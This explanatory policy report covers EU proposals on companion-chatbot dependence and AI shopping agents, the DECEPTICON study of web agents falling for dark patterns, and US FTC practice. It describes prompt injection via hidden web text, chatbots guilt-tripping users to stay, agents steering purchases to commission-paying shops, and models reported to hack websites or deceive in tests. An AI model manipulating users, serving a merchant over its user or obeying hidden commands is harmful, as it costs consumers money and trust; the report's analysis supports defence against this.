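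If she did use the chat, the false ten-minute deadline would still be on the blacklist, because the old entries carry over. The line about missing her is harder to classify, because saying it once is not a repeated request to reverse a decision and does not plainly tell her that leaving is wrong. If the chatbot made three more appeals before processing the cancellation, it would come much closer to at least two of the ten designs, and the authority would not have to prove that any of the appeals had worked.

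A court might find her loneliness too ordinary to impair her judgement, in which case it would not meet the new test of vulnerability. That finding would also weaken a case under Article 13. The company knows with reasonable certainty that she is lonely at night, because it has recorded this, but it would deny that her loneliness makes her vulnerable. It would also argue that a discount lowers her price, so the authority would have to show that paying for the extra months harms her.

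Article 17 would give her the most distinctive new protection. The company would have to let her turn off the simulated relationship if it encourages her to stay too long. If she turned it off in the spring and the chatbot still said in December that it would miss her, the company would probably be in breach, whatever effect the message had on her. If she never opened the settings, she would have to rely on the general ban in Article 10, where it is disputed whether a chatbot's reply is part of an interface. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI, found existing EU law promising but of limited practical use against designs that create dependency. Article 17 would do little to change that for people who are too attached to the chatbot to want to turn the simulated relationship off.

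## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Someone is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if she needs it to manage her feelings and suffers when she cannot use it. Often she also neglects other parts of her life. Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of dependence between romantic partners. The proposed KIDS Act would make it a legal concept, but only to protect minors.

### Frequent use, habit, attachment and dependence

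Emotional dependence on a chatbot is different from heavy use, habit and attachment. A student who spends three hours a day with a chatbot before her exams is a heavy user, but she isn't dependent on it if she forgets about it once they are over. A boy who opens a companion app whenever he sits down on the bus has a habit, but he doesn't mind when his battery dies. Attachment is a bond with one particular chatbot. A girl may be fond of hers, tell it about her life and know she would be sad if the company closed it down, yet still see her friends and sleep well. She has become dependent if she can't calm down on an evening without it, or if she has stopped confiding in anyone else.

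Surveys measure use more easily than dependence. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among those who used generative AI, 92% said they spent more time than they would like on at least one such tool. Of those who used AI companions, 59% said this about them, compared with 45% for users of general-purpose tools. Failing to cut down can be a sign of dependence, but many people also say they watch more television than they would like, and Galissaire warns against treating the answers as evidence of addiction. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. This may only mean that unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out AI companions.

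### Why a test of one decision fits badly

The UCPD's general tests and the AI Act's main ban on manipulation ask whether a practice leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Suppose a 15-year-old chats with a companion for 20 minutes a day in September, and its messages lead her to spend 5% longer each week. After 26 weeks her daily use is

20 × 1.05²⁶ ≈ 71 minutes.

In the first week, the increase was one minute. An authority examining any one message, or even any one week, would find nothing that looked like a material distortion.

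Existing law takes some account of persistent pressure and of small harms that add up. It is harder to compare the girl's decision with the one she would have made without the practice. By March she opens the app because she wants to, and six months of messages have helped to produce that wish. Roeingh describes this as a shift in the question from what the AI says to what the interaction becomes. To make the comparison, an authority would have to imagine a girl with different wishes, and it would struggle to identify the evening on which her decision went wrong.

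### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would regulate the chatbot's design rather than the child's decisions. Under Article 14(1)(a), providers of chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". An authority would not have to find a child who had become dependent or prove significant harm, but it would have to show that the chatbot simulated a relationship. A homework tool would therefore probably fall outside the rule, even if a pupil panicked without it.

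According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence.

Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot may not by default use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or its analysis of them, in later ones, except where safety requires it. According to Recital 32, lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Remembering past conversations also makes a companion chatbot feel more like someone who knows the child.

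The words "by default" suggest that someone could switch memory on. If the child can switch it on herself, a companion chatbot could ask her to, and few lonely children would refuse. It is also unclear what counts as a later conversation in an app that shows a single continuous thread.

Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is awkward because a company with 30 employees can have a million users, and an assessment before release is less able than later monitoring to detect a problem that takes months to develop.

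If a social network, video service or game contains a chatbot, the provider also may not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make opting out easy. Children under 13 could use chatbots only through parental tools. Members of the European Parliament went further in *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, proposing a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents authorise their use. Galissaire asks why the KIDS Act would generally bar under-13s from having social media accounts but let them use companions under supervision, and wants evidence for the distinction.

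### The same duties for companions and general chatbots

The duties are identical for AI companions and "general conversational chatbots", and the evidence supports this choice. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant, while British policy focuses on romantic companions. In the French survey, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. If the duties covered only companions, a company could also avoid them by calling its product an assistant.

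Equal treatment has a drawback, because a general chatbot has more harmless uses for memory. A maths tutor is less useful if it cannot retain from one day to the next which fractions a pupil found difficult, and a record of wrong answers does not make the pupil emotionally dependent. A rule that restricted only memory of personal matters would avoid this problem, but the chatbot would then have to identify what is personal, which is difficult when a message mixes the two, as when a pupil writes that she cried over her fractions.

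### Comfort, hurt feelings and a forgotten warning

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that nobody at his new school talks to him. The chatbot says that this sounds hard, asks about his day and suggests sitting with a boy he likes from chemistry class. Article 14 does not ban emotional engagement, so this reply should be lawful. If he gets an equally kind reply every night for five months and never speaks to anyone at school, each reply is still harmless on its own, but a sensible authority would look at whether the chatbot kept steering him towards other people or gradually replaced them. It would also consider age, since the same design may affect a 10-year-old differently.

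In the second case, a 13-year-old says she has to go to dinner, and her companion chatbot replies that it hurts when she leaves and that nobody else understands her. This looks like a plain breach, although Roeingh places such behaviour in the grey area where regular use turns into reliance. The chatbot simulates a hurt friend and implies that the people she is about to eat with do not understand her, when an ordinary goodbye would have served her just as well. In the farewell experiments, emotional replies kept adults chatting for longer. This would help to show that the risk was foreseeable, though it does not prove dependence.

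In the third case, by contrast, the problem is that the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations. On Monday evening, a child tells it that he has thought about suicide. On Tuesday, he mentions that he is giving his guitar to his brother, and the chatbot calls this generous. Given what he said on Monday, it should have asked how he was and directed him to someone who could help.

The safety exception would let the chatbot use what he said on Monday, but may not require it to. If the exception is only a permission, a company that deletes everything complies with the memory rule, and an authority would have to argue that the company's risk assessment was inadequate. A provider that uses the exception has to scan children's conversations for signs of danger and keep some of what it finds. A short note that a child may be at risk would be enough to change Tuesday's reply, whereas a full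 transcript of Monday's conversation would give the companion much more material for the intimacy that the rule is meant to limit.

### Objections and replies

Roeingh doubts that anyone can say where attachment ends and dependence begins, although Article 14 calls for providers to predict this. The objection is a good one, since a company might respond by making its chatbot cold to every child or by claiming that all its users are merely attached. But the law often regulates risks that have no sharp boundary, and many of the designs that matter here are easy to recognise, such as a chatbot claiming to be irreplaceable, which it does not need to do to comfort someone. Guidance with examples for different ages would settle many of the remaining cases.

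Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover model training, although a chatbot's friendly manner can come from its training. One reply is that the article covers "system behaviours", so a provider is responsible for clinginess whatever caused it. Regulating the result also leaves engineers free to choose the method. This works well for a company that trains its own model, but a start-up that rents one may only be able to give it written instructions, which do not always override what the model has learned.

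Some children would lose support that helps them. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favours parental controls over bans and sweeping restrictions because families and children differ. They do differ, but the French survey gives reason to doubt that parents can take the main responsibility. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly by their own account, but only 26% did by their parents' account. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with it. A child whose trouble is at home may also be talking to a chatbot precisely because her parents are not watching. Article 14 would let her keep talking to it while removing the behaviour most likely to make it hard for her to stop, provided companies do not overreact.

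The last objection concerns age checks. Galissaire explains that the duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18, so a service must either check ages or treat unchecked users as minors. California's new chatbot law gives companies a similar choice. Adults may dislike proving their age to an app in which they confide, and Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports critics' fears that protection based on age alone could deepen the exclusion of disabled people, migrants and the undocumented. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could also face new obligations.

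A provider can avoid the checks by giving everyone the safer version. This is reasonable for a search assistant, which loses little by not acting like a friend, but it is not a solution for a company whose adult customers pay for a chatbot that does.

### Evidence of dependence over months

The expert panel that advised the Commission wanted platforms to bear the burden of proving that their services are safe for children, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Proof about dependence has to come from studies that follow the same people over time, but the existing ones are short and their results are mixed.

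*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people, who were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but tended to produce less dependence. A provider that only banned intimate subjects might therefore fail to reduce dependence.

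That experiment had no group without a chatbot, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included one in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about light use, but it is little evidence about heavy use, such as chatting late into the night.

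The closest test of Article 14's central idea is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), with 3,532 participants. The study varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. This weakens the claim that simulated friendship is good for people. The study also suggests that a provider should not test only the most relationship-seeking version of its chatbot, because a more moderate one may create a stronger bond.

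All three experiments recruited adults and lasted about a month or less, whereas the KIDS Act concerns children and patterns that may take much longer to develop. A provider could run a better study by removing simulated affection for a random half of its existing users and following both halves for six months. It could not ethically do the opposite and make a chatbot encourage more attachment to see how many children became dependent. The study would ask about distress when the app is unavailable, failed attempts to cut down and time with friends, since hours of use alone cannot separate dependence from enthusiasm. It would also have to follow users who leave, because otherwise the most attached users would gradually make up more of the sample.

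If 5% of users became dependent on the ordinary version and 3% on the gentler one, such a study would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large provider could easily manage that, but it might not want to know the answer. Acting on it could also be costly. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to rivals that do not. A binding duty reduces that disadvantage, at least among companies that authorities can enforce it against.

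### Adults

Article 14 does not protect users whom the provider has established to be over 18. Once the provider has confirmed that a girl has turned 18, a chatbot that was barred from acting as her friend could start recalling her secrets and telling her it misses her. There is a decent argument for treating adults differently, since they may choose relationships that others think bad for them, and some companion users say the app helps. But the mechanism of dependence does not change at 18, and the experiments that raise concern about it studied adults.

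The number of adults affected could be large even if the share is tiny. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was at least 1.2 million people. However, attachment is not always dependence, and the estimate relies on OpenAI's own classification.

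Adults would have to rely on more general laws. BEUC finds that Article 5 of the AI Act is of limited use against companion chatbots, partly because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative. The Replika decision did not address emotional dependence. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU regulation insufficient and looked to the DFA to fill the gap. Article 17 of the Commission's eventual proposal leaves it to adults to turn off the simulated relationship.

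Article 14 could protect a lonely adult who subscribes to a companion chatbot only if the company had never checked her age and therefore had to treat her as a minor. A company selling a chatbot that remembers users and expresses affection has a strong incentive to check.

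## Conflicts of interest in AI shopping agents

A shopping agent, meaning software that chooses or makes purchases for a consumer, can spend her money without persuading her of anything, whereas a companion chatbot has to persuade its user before the company earns anything. The agent's provider may steer her purchases towards shops that pay it, or a shop may use its website to trick the agent into buying something she does not want. These problems need different rules, because an honest provider can still sell an agent that is easy to trick.

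Most people still use AI for advice and buy things themselves. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), cites a McKinsey survey in which 63% of EU consumers used AI tools to compare offers and learn about products. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which most consumers were not yet ready to give an agent control of their money.

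### Agents that steer their own users

The provider of a shopping agent has a conflict of interest if it sells its own products or earns money from particular shops. Search engines have had the same conflict for years, but a shopper can scroll past a sponsored result, whereas she learns what an agent chose only after the purchase if it has already bought the product.

Busch thinks existing EU rules on disclosing how rankings work probably extend to agents, because the rules' wording does not depend on the technology. It is less obvious how they apply to an agent that buys one item without ranking options for the user. He also discusses the worry that agents could become "manipulation engines", since they may have access to a user's calendar, emails and past purchases. For example, an agent that knows about a wedding on Saturday could wait until Thursday, when there is no time left to look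 elsewhere, and then propose a gift from the shop that pays the highest commission.

Article 26 of the proposed DFA deals with such conflicts. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Busch considers Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal, and the duty to inform is meant to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents", which take instructions from the consumer while also serving a merchant.

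### What Articles 26 and 27 would require

The DFA's term for a shopping agent is "automated system". Article 3 defines this as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without needing human intervention. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it might cover a simple program that orders printer ink whenever a cartridge runs low. Dolejš adds that software remains covered even if the user approves every purchase.

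Article 26 would bind any trader that offers such a system to consumers, whether it is a retailer with its own assistant or a company whose agent buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three levels of confirmation:

- She confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
- She confirms only certain contracts, using criteria she sets herself, such as a maximum price.
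- She confirms nothing, and the agent concludes contracts alone.

The consumer could change her choice at any time, and the trader would have to send her a lasting record of it, for example by email. Each time before asking for her consent, the agent would have to give her the main information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

Under the Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys online must explicitly acknowledge that she has to pay, usually by pressing a button. In July, before the proposal, Busch raised the question of whether an agent could do this for her, and the answer was unclear. The third level makes little sense unless an agent can give this acknowledgment.

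*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) explains that Article 27 would ease information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated. This makes some sense, because no person would read the information at the time. But a customer may need it later to complain, so the agent should at least store it.

Under Article 26(4)(b), as Legal 500 explains, the agent would have to disclose any money its provider gets for suggesting a purchase, and any other conflict of interest involving the shop. It would then need the consumer's approval, even if she had chosen the third level. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, a large exception because a hidden commission on a loan could cost a consumer far more than one on a kitchen appliance. Other laws govern the sale of financial products, but Busch points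 out that insurance law, for instance, also assumes a human customer who receives standard information and then decides.

### A blender and a five-euro commission

Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a particular blender. One shop sells it for €40. Another sells it for €46 and pays the agent's provider a €5 commission. Delivery and service are the same. The table shows what the agent could do at each level.

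| Level the user chose | €40 blender, no commission | €46 blender, €5 commission |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | Ask first, giving the price and the seller | Ask first, and disclose the commission |
| Confirm only purchases above €50 | Buy without asking | Disclose the commission and ask |
| Confirm nothing | Buy without asking | Disclose the commission and ask |

The user would pay €6 extra for the more expensive blender. The provider would receive €5 of that, and the shop would keep €41, which is €1 more than its rival charges. Both businesses would therefore gain at the user's expense.

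The conflict rule matters most at the second and third levels, where it stops conflicted agents from buying on their own. Legal 500 says this makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". An agent funded by subscriptions could finish the shopping while its user sleeps, but one funded by commissions would have to wait until she wakes up. This gives providers a commercial reason to avoid commissions, which may be the rule's most useful effect.

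A retailer's own assistant is a harder case because the provider and the merchant are the same company. If a supermarket's agent reorders milk from the supermarket, a strict reading would require a prompt each time. A looser reading would exempt the supermarket because the customer already knows who is selling the milk, but she may not know that the assistant gives priority to the brand with the highest margin.

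### Approving without reading

The conflict rule, as the William Fry lawyers describe it, is weaker than the duty of loyalty they call it, which would oblige an agent to put its principal first. The rule does not stop the agent from proposing the €46 blender, and it requires the agent to disclose the commission but not the cheaper offer. A user who sees the prompt "Blender, €46. We receive a commission from this shop. Buy?" might reasonably conclude that €46 is the normal price. Leaving out the €40 offer might be a misleading omission, but the authority would then have to show that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

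Many people also approve prompts without reading them. If 1,000 users received this one and 700 approved it automatically, they would together overpay

700 × €6 = €4,200,

and the provider would earn €3,500 in commission without breaking the rule once. Warnings and labels had no significant effect in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, so even users who read the prompt may follow the agent's suggestion. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the DFA in general for leaving too much of the work to users, and the blender prompt is a good example of what worries her.

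Frequent disclosures could make this worse. If every shop paid the provider the same €5, the agent would have no financial reason to prefer one shop over another, but it would still have to display the disclosure before every purchase, including the cheapest. After twenty harmless prompts, few users would look closely at the one shown before a purchase where the commission did cost them money.

These prompts may still work better than cookie banners. A cookie banner blocks a page that people want to read, so they click whatever makes it go away, whereas if they ignore the agent's prompt, the agent buys nothing. A missing disclosure would also be easy to punish, because a breach of Article 26 would be automatically unfair. The provider's logs would show how quickly people approved, and if 95% did so within a second, the provider could hardly claim that they had made an informed choice.

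Busch suggests going further, with "loyalty by design" obligations for providers alongside transparency about commercial relationships. He also proposes mandatory circuit-breakers, which would require a human to confirm purchases above a certain value or in certain categories. These would limit the damage from expensive mistakes but would not help with small purchases, such as a €46 blender.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a stricter model, the AI Agent Act, which contains duties that users cannot waive, including duties to avoid self-dealing and not to use customers' data for advertising. Under such a duty, the agent could not recommend the more expensive blender just to earn the commission, no matter how many prompts the user had approved. The firm expects that these duties could push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who cannot afford a subscription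 might then lose access to a free agent that was still useful to them. A narrower rule could allow commissions but require the agent to show the cheapest equivalent offer next to any offer that earns one. This would work well for products like blenders, but it would work badly for holidays because hardly any two holiday offers are equivalent.

### Testing whether websites can trick agents

Even an agent whose provider takes no commissions has to use other companies' websites. Busch expects agents to resist some dark patterns better than people do. Software is presumably immune to confirmshaming, for example, and a countdown timer may not hurry it. He calls this benefit plausible but unproven, and the main experiment on the question gives good reason to doubt it.

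*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested web agents, which use a language model to operate a browser, on 700 tasks containing dark patterns. In one, the agent has to buy a bouquet for less than $30 on a site that preselects premium shipping. An attentive agent could complete every task and avoid the dark pattern. Language models generated the websites for 600 of the tasks, and each of these sites had a second version without the dark pattern. The other 100 tasks used saved copies of real websites.

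Six agents each attempted every task ten times. A dark pattern counted as effective if it achieved its intended result, even if the agent also completed the task. For comparison, 200 people did a selection of the tasks without any warning about dark patterns.

On the generated sites, the dark patterns worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31.0% for people. On the copies of real sites, they worked in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts, compared with 33.4% for people. Without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and none ended up with the unwanted result. The tasks were therefore easy, and the dark patterns caused the failures.

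The next table gives the results by type of pattern on the generated sites.

| Type of pattern | Worked on agents (lowest to highest) | Worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as an extra item in the basket | 50.0% to 86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency, such as a countdown timer | 50.0% to 87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection, such as a trick question | 47.4% to 65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof, such as claims of popularity | 60.0% to 94.1% | 17.7% |
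| Obstruction, such as difficult cancellation | 85.7% to 100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action, such as compulsory registration | 45.5% to 72.2% | 33.8% |

Software does not feel hurried, so the figures for urgency are the most surprising. An agent can be misled without feeling anything, however, because it may treat "only two left" as information about the product. One agent looking for the best air fryer closed a pop-up that urged it to secure a particular model, but later reasoned that the pop-up might be a clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought it.

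That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was more susceptible when it could reason for longer. When Cuvin and colleagues raised its reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the share of dark patterns that were effective rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. They found a similar increase with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family and concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. That conclusion may be too strong, because some of Gemini's increase may have occurred only because the model got far enough to encounter the dark pattern. At the lowest reasoning limit, it completed only 16.4% of tasks, so in at least 46% of attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the dark pattern.

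Warnings helped agents somewhat. They completed an average of 23.4% of tasks without any defence, 42.6% when their instructions explained dark patterns, and 58.3% when a second model pointed out the suspicious element. People completed 81.0% without help. Agents could still fail after recognising a trick. One correctly identified a double negative as deceptive and worked through it, but then agreed to share the user's data.

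All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to agents on sale in December 2026. Developers may since have trained their models to resist dark patterns, as Cuvin and colleagues recommended. The method is easier to reuse, and *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach with TrickyArena, a test environment in which researchers run an agent through a scenario and record its actions.

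Other attacks affect only software. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a web page, perhaps in white text on a white background, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. An attacker can also make a model misidentify a product by changing its photograph in ways too small for a person to notice.

### The average consumer when software reads the page

The average consumer is a person, and Article 10 of the proposed DFA likewise protects consumers, not their software, from manipulative interfaces. If hidden text on a shop's page makes an agent buy three blenders, the shop could argue that it deceived no consumer, because the user never saw the page and a person viewing it would have noticed nothing wrong. Busch considers the lack of any provision protecting agents from manipulation one of the most urgent gaps in EU law.

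A court could close part of this gap by focusing on the result. The user delegated her decision to the agent, the shop interfered with the agent, and she ended up with a contract she would not otherwise have made. That reading fits the purpose of consumer law, but it stretches a test based on what a reasonably observant person would notice.

Replacing the average consumer with an "average agent" would create its own problems. The *DECEPTICON* results show that agents differ widely, and an update can change one overnight, so a small shop cannot be expected to know how each will read its page. It would be fairer to ask whether the shop used a technique that serves no purpose for human visitors, such as invisible instructions, or one that is unlawful whoever reads it. For example, the DFA's blacklist would already cover a preselected warranty, so an authority would not have to decide whether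 the customer was a person or a program.

Manipulation might be easier to prove when the target is an agent rather than a person. An authority can run the same agent on the page a hundred times with the suspicious element and a hundred times without it. The comparison gives direct evidence of what the agent would otherwise have bought, which nobody can obtain for a human consumer. For this test to work, the provider would have to preserve the version of the model that made the purchase.

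### Who bears the loss

Suppose the shop selling the €40 blender preselects a €12 warranty and the agent buys both. According to the recitals to Article 26, using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even at the third level, so the user could normally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days, as with other online shopping. But she would first have to notice the warranty, and someone who delegates shopping to save time may not check the receipts.

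If a hidden command makes the agent send €400 to a fraudster, a right to withdraw does little to help the consumer, who would have to recover the money from her bank or the agent's provider. Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the provider and the trader, and that the division will also depend on other laws, such as those on product liability and payments. It may also be unclear which trader is responsible, because both a page's owner and its advertisers can put dark patterns on it.

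In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated a preliminary injunction Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law. According to Legal 500, the DFA contains a comparable premise, under which an agent that follows a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer.

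Treating the agent's actions as the user's own helps consumers who want to use an agent on a reluctant shop's website, but it could count against them when something goes wrong. A provider could say that the user chose the third level and accepted the risk. It would be more sensible to make the business that planted the trick pay, and to turn to the provider when nobody can find that business. The provider can test its agent against known tricks and spread the remaining losses across all its customers, while the user can do little except go back to confirming every purchase herself.

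## How the United States and the United Kingdom treat AI-driven manipulation

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national law that bans manipulative AI as such, so their authorities rely mostly on general consumer law. British law still closely resembles the UCPD. The main American provision, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is much shorter and prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

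### Deception and unfairness

In a 2016 policy statement, the FTC describes a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their conduct or decisions. Sharma explains in *Dark Patterns and Digital Manipulation* that the FTC does not have to prove that the trader meant to deceive anyone or that the practice misled most consumers. If a trader targets a particular group, the FTC judges the practice from that group's standpoint. Its 1983 statement on deception gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially open to exaggerated claims about cures.

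A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC set out this test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so 6,000 subscribers losing €60 each would matter more under this test than under the AI Act. Emotional harm alone ordinarily does not make a practice unfair.

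Unfairness is the better fit for manipulation that contains no false statement. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an FTC rule against harsh credit terms even though lenders argued that a practice could be unfair only if the seller used deceit or coercion or withheld important information. But a practice is unfair only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and American law generally expects people to protect themselves by refusing a bad offer. The 1980 statement covers sellers who exploit an obstacle to free decision-making, such as those who sell fake cures to people with cancer. The customer who gets a burger coupon at midnight faces no such obstacle, since she can ignore the coupon.

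The FTC also has historical reasons for caution. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that in 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* warned of a "great national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency's powers. According to an FTC account, the agency almost entirely avoided using its unfairness authority in the 1990s.

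The FTC's detailed rules mostly concern information and choice. Its Funeral Rule, for example, requires funeral directors to give customers itemised prices and lets customers buy only what they want. The rule would help the widower find the plain coffin, but it would not forbid the funeral director's remark about how much other families cared.

### The Amazon Prime settlement

The main American dark-pattern case concerned Amazon's Prime subscription. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made cancellation difficult. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes frequent mentions of "accidental" sign-ups in internal documents, and requests from employees to fix the problem. In other documents that the FTC obtained, staff called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

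Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a trial scheduled to last 30 days, according to Alston & Bird (2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, an average of about $43 for each of the estimated 35 million people affected. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither the company nor the two executives the FTC also sued admitted guilt.

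The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping", wording that is close to confirmshaming. Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up.

The penalty depended on a second law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires online sellers of subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC generally cannot seek a penalty for a first breach of section 5 alone, and in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) the Supreme Court barred the method the agency had mostly used to win refunds. The owner of a chatbot that manipulated someone into a one-off purchase, such as an expensive sofa, would therefore face much less financial risk than the owner of one that did the same with a subscription.

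The case concerned enrolment and cancellation pages, so it did not test how section 5 applies to a sales conversation that adapts to one person.

### What the FTC has done about chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children (recipients listed in Bloomberg Government, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025). The agency also asked how they make money from user engagement and how they approve characters, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The answers could show whether a company rewards its chatbot for keeping children talking.

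The FTC used a power meant for market studies. Such studies usually end in a report, sometimes after several years, but the agency can also use the findings in investigations (Claims Journal, 2025).

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that a company could be deceiving users if it intentionally designs an AI system to pursue undisclosed objectives that they would not reasonably expect, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026). Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* notes that this would extend deception from claims about AI products to the design of the models themselves.

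The FTC's announcement (2026) focuses on ideology. The agency objects, for example, to companies that alter a model's answers to comply with Colorado's AI law, and suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require such changes. But its reasoning would apply equally to the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which promoted sponsored books to people who thought it was only helping them choose.

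The theory generally does not cover accidental errors, and a company can reduce its liability with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect. This makes the theory less useful against manipulation that works despite a warning.

The FTC's actual AI cases have been more conventional. Free Press (2026), an American campaign group, describes them as cases about deceptive claims concerning AI. In August 2026, for instance, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total over what the FTC (2026) called false claims to their customers about an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service. The FTC did not need to show that any AI system had manipulated anyone.

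In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency also planned to make executives testify, according to Curi. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concern possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so manipulation of customers may be a small part of it. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is at least considering whether the companies misled people about safety.

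### State laws on chatbots and pricing

Several states regulate chatbots or personalised prices more directly. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using the app, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore does little to stop chatbots from pleading with adult users to stay.

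Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that they need not wait for a regulator to act. New York also requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to regularly remind people that they are not talking to a human, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

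New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses that personalise a price with an algorithm to display this sentence near it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." After warning a business, the attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Retailers challenged the law as forced speech, but a federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025. The law does not prohibit personalised prices, and it exempts discounts offered to existing subscribers, such as the companion chatbot's.

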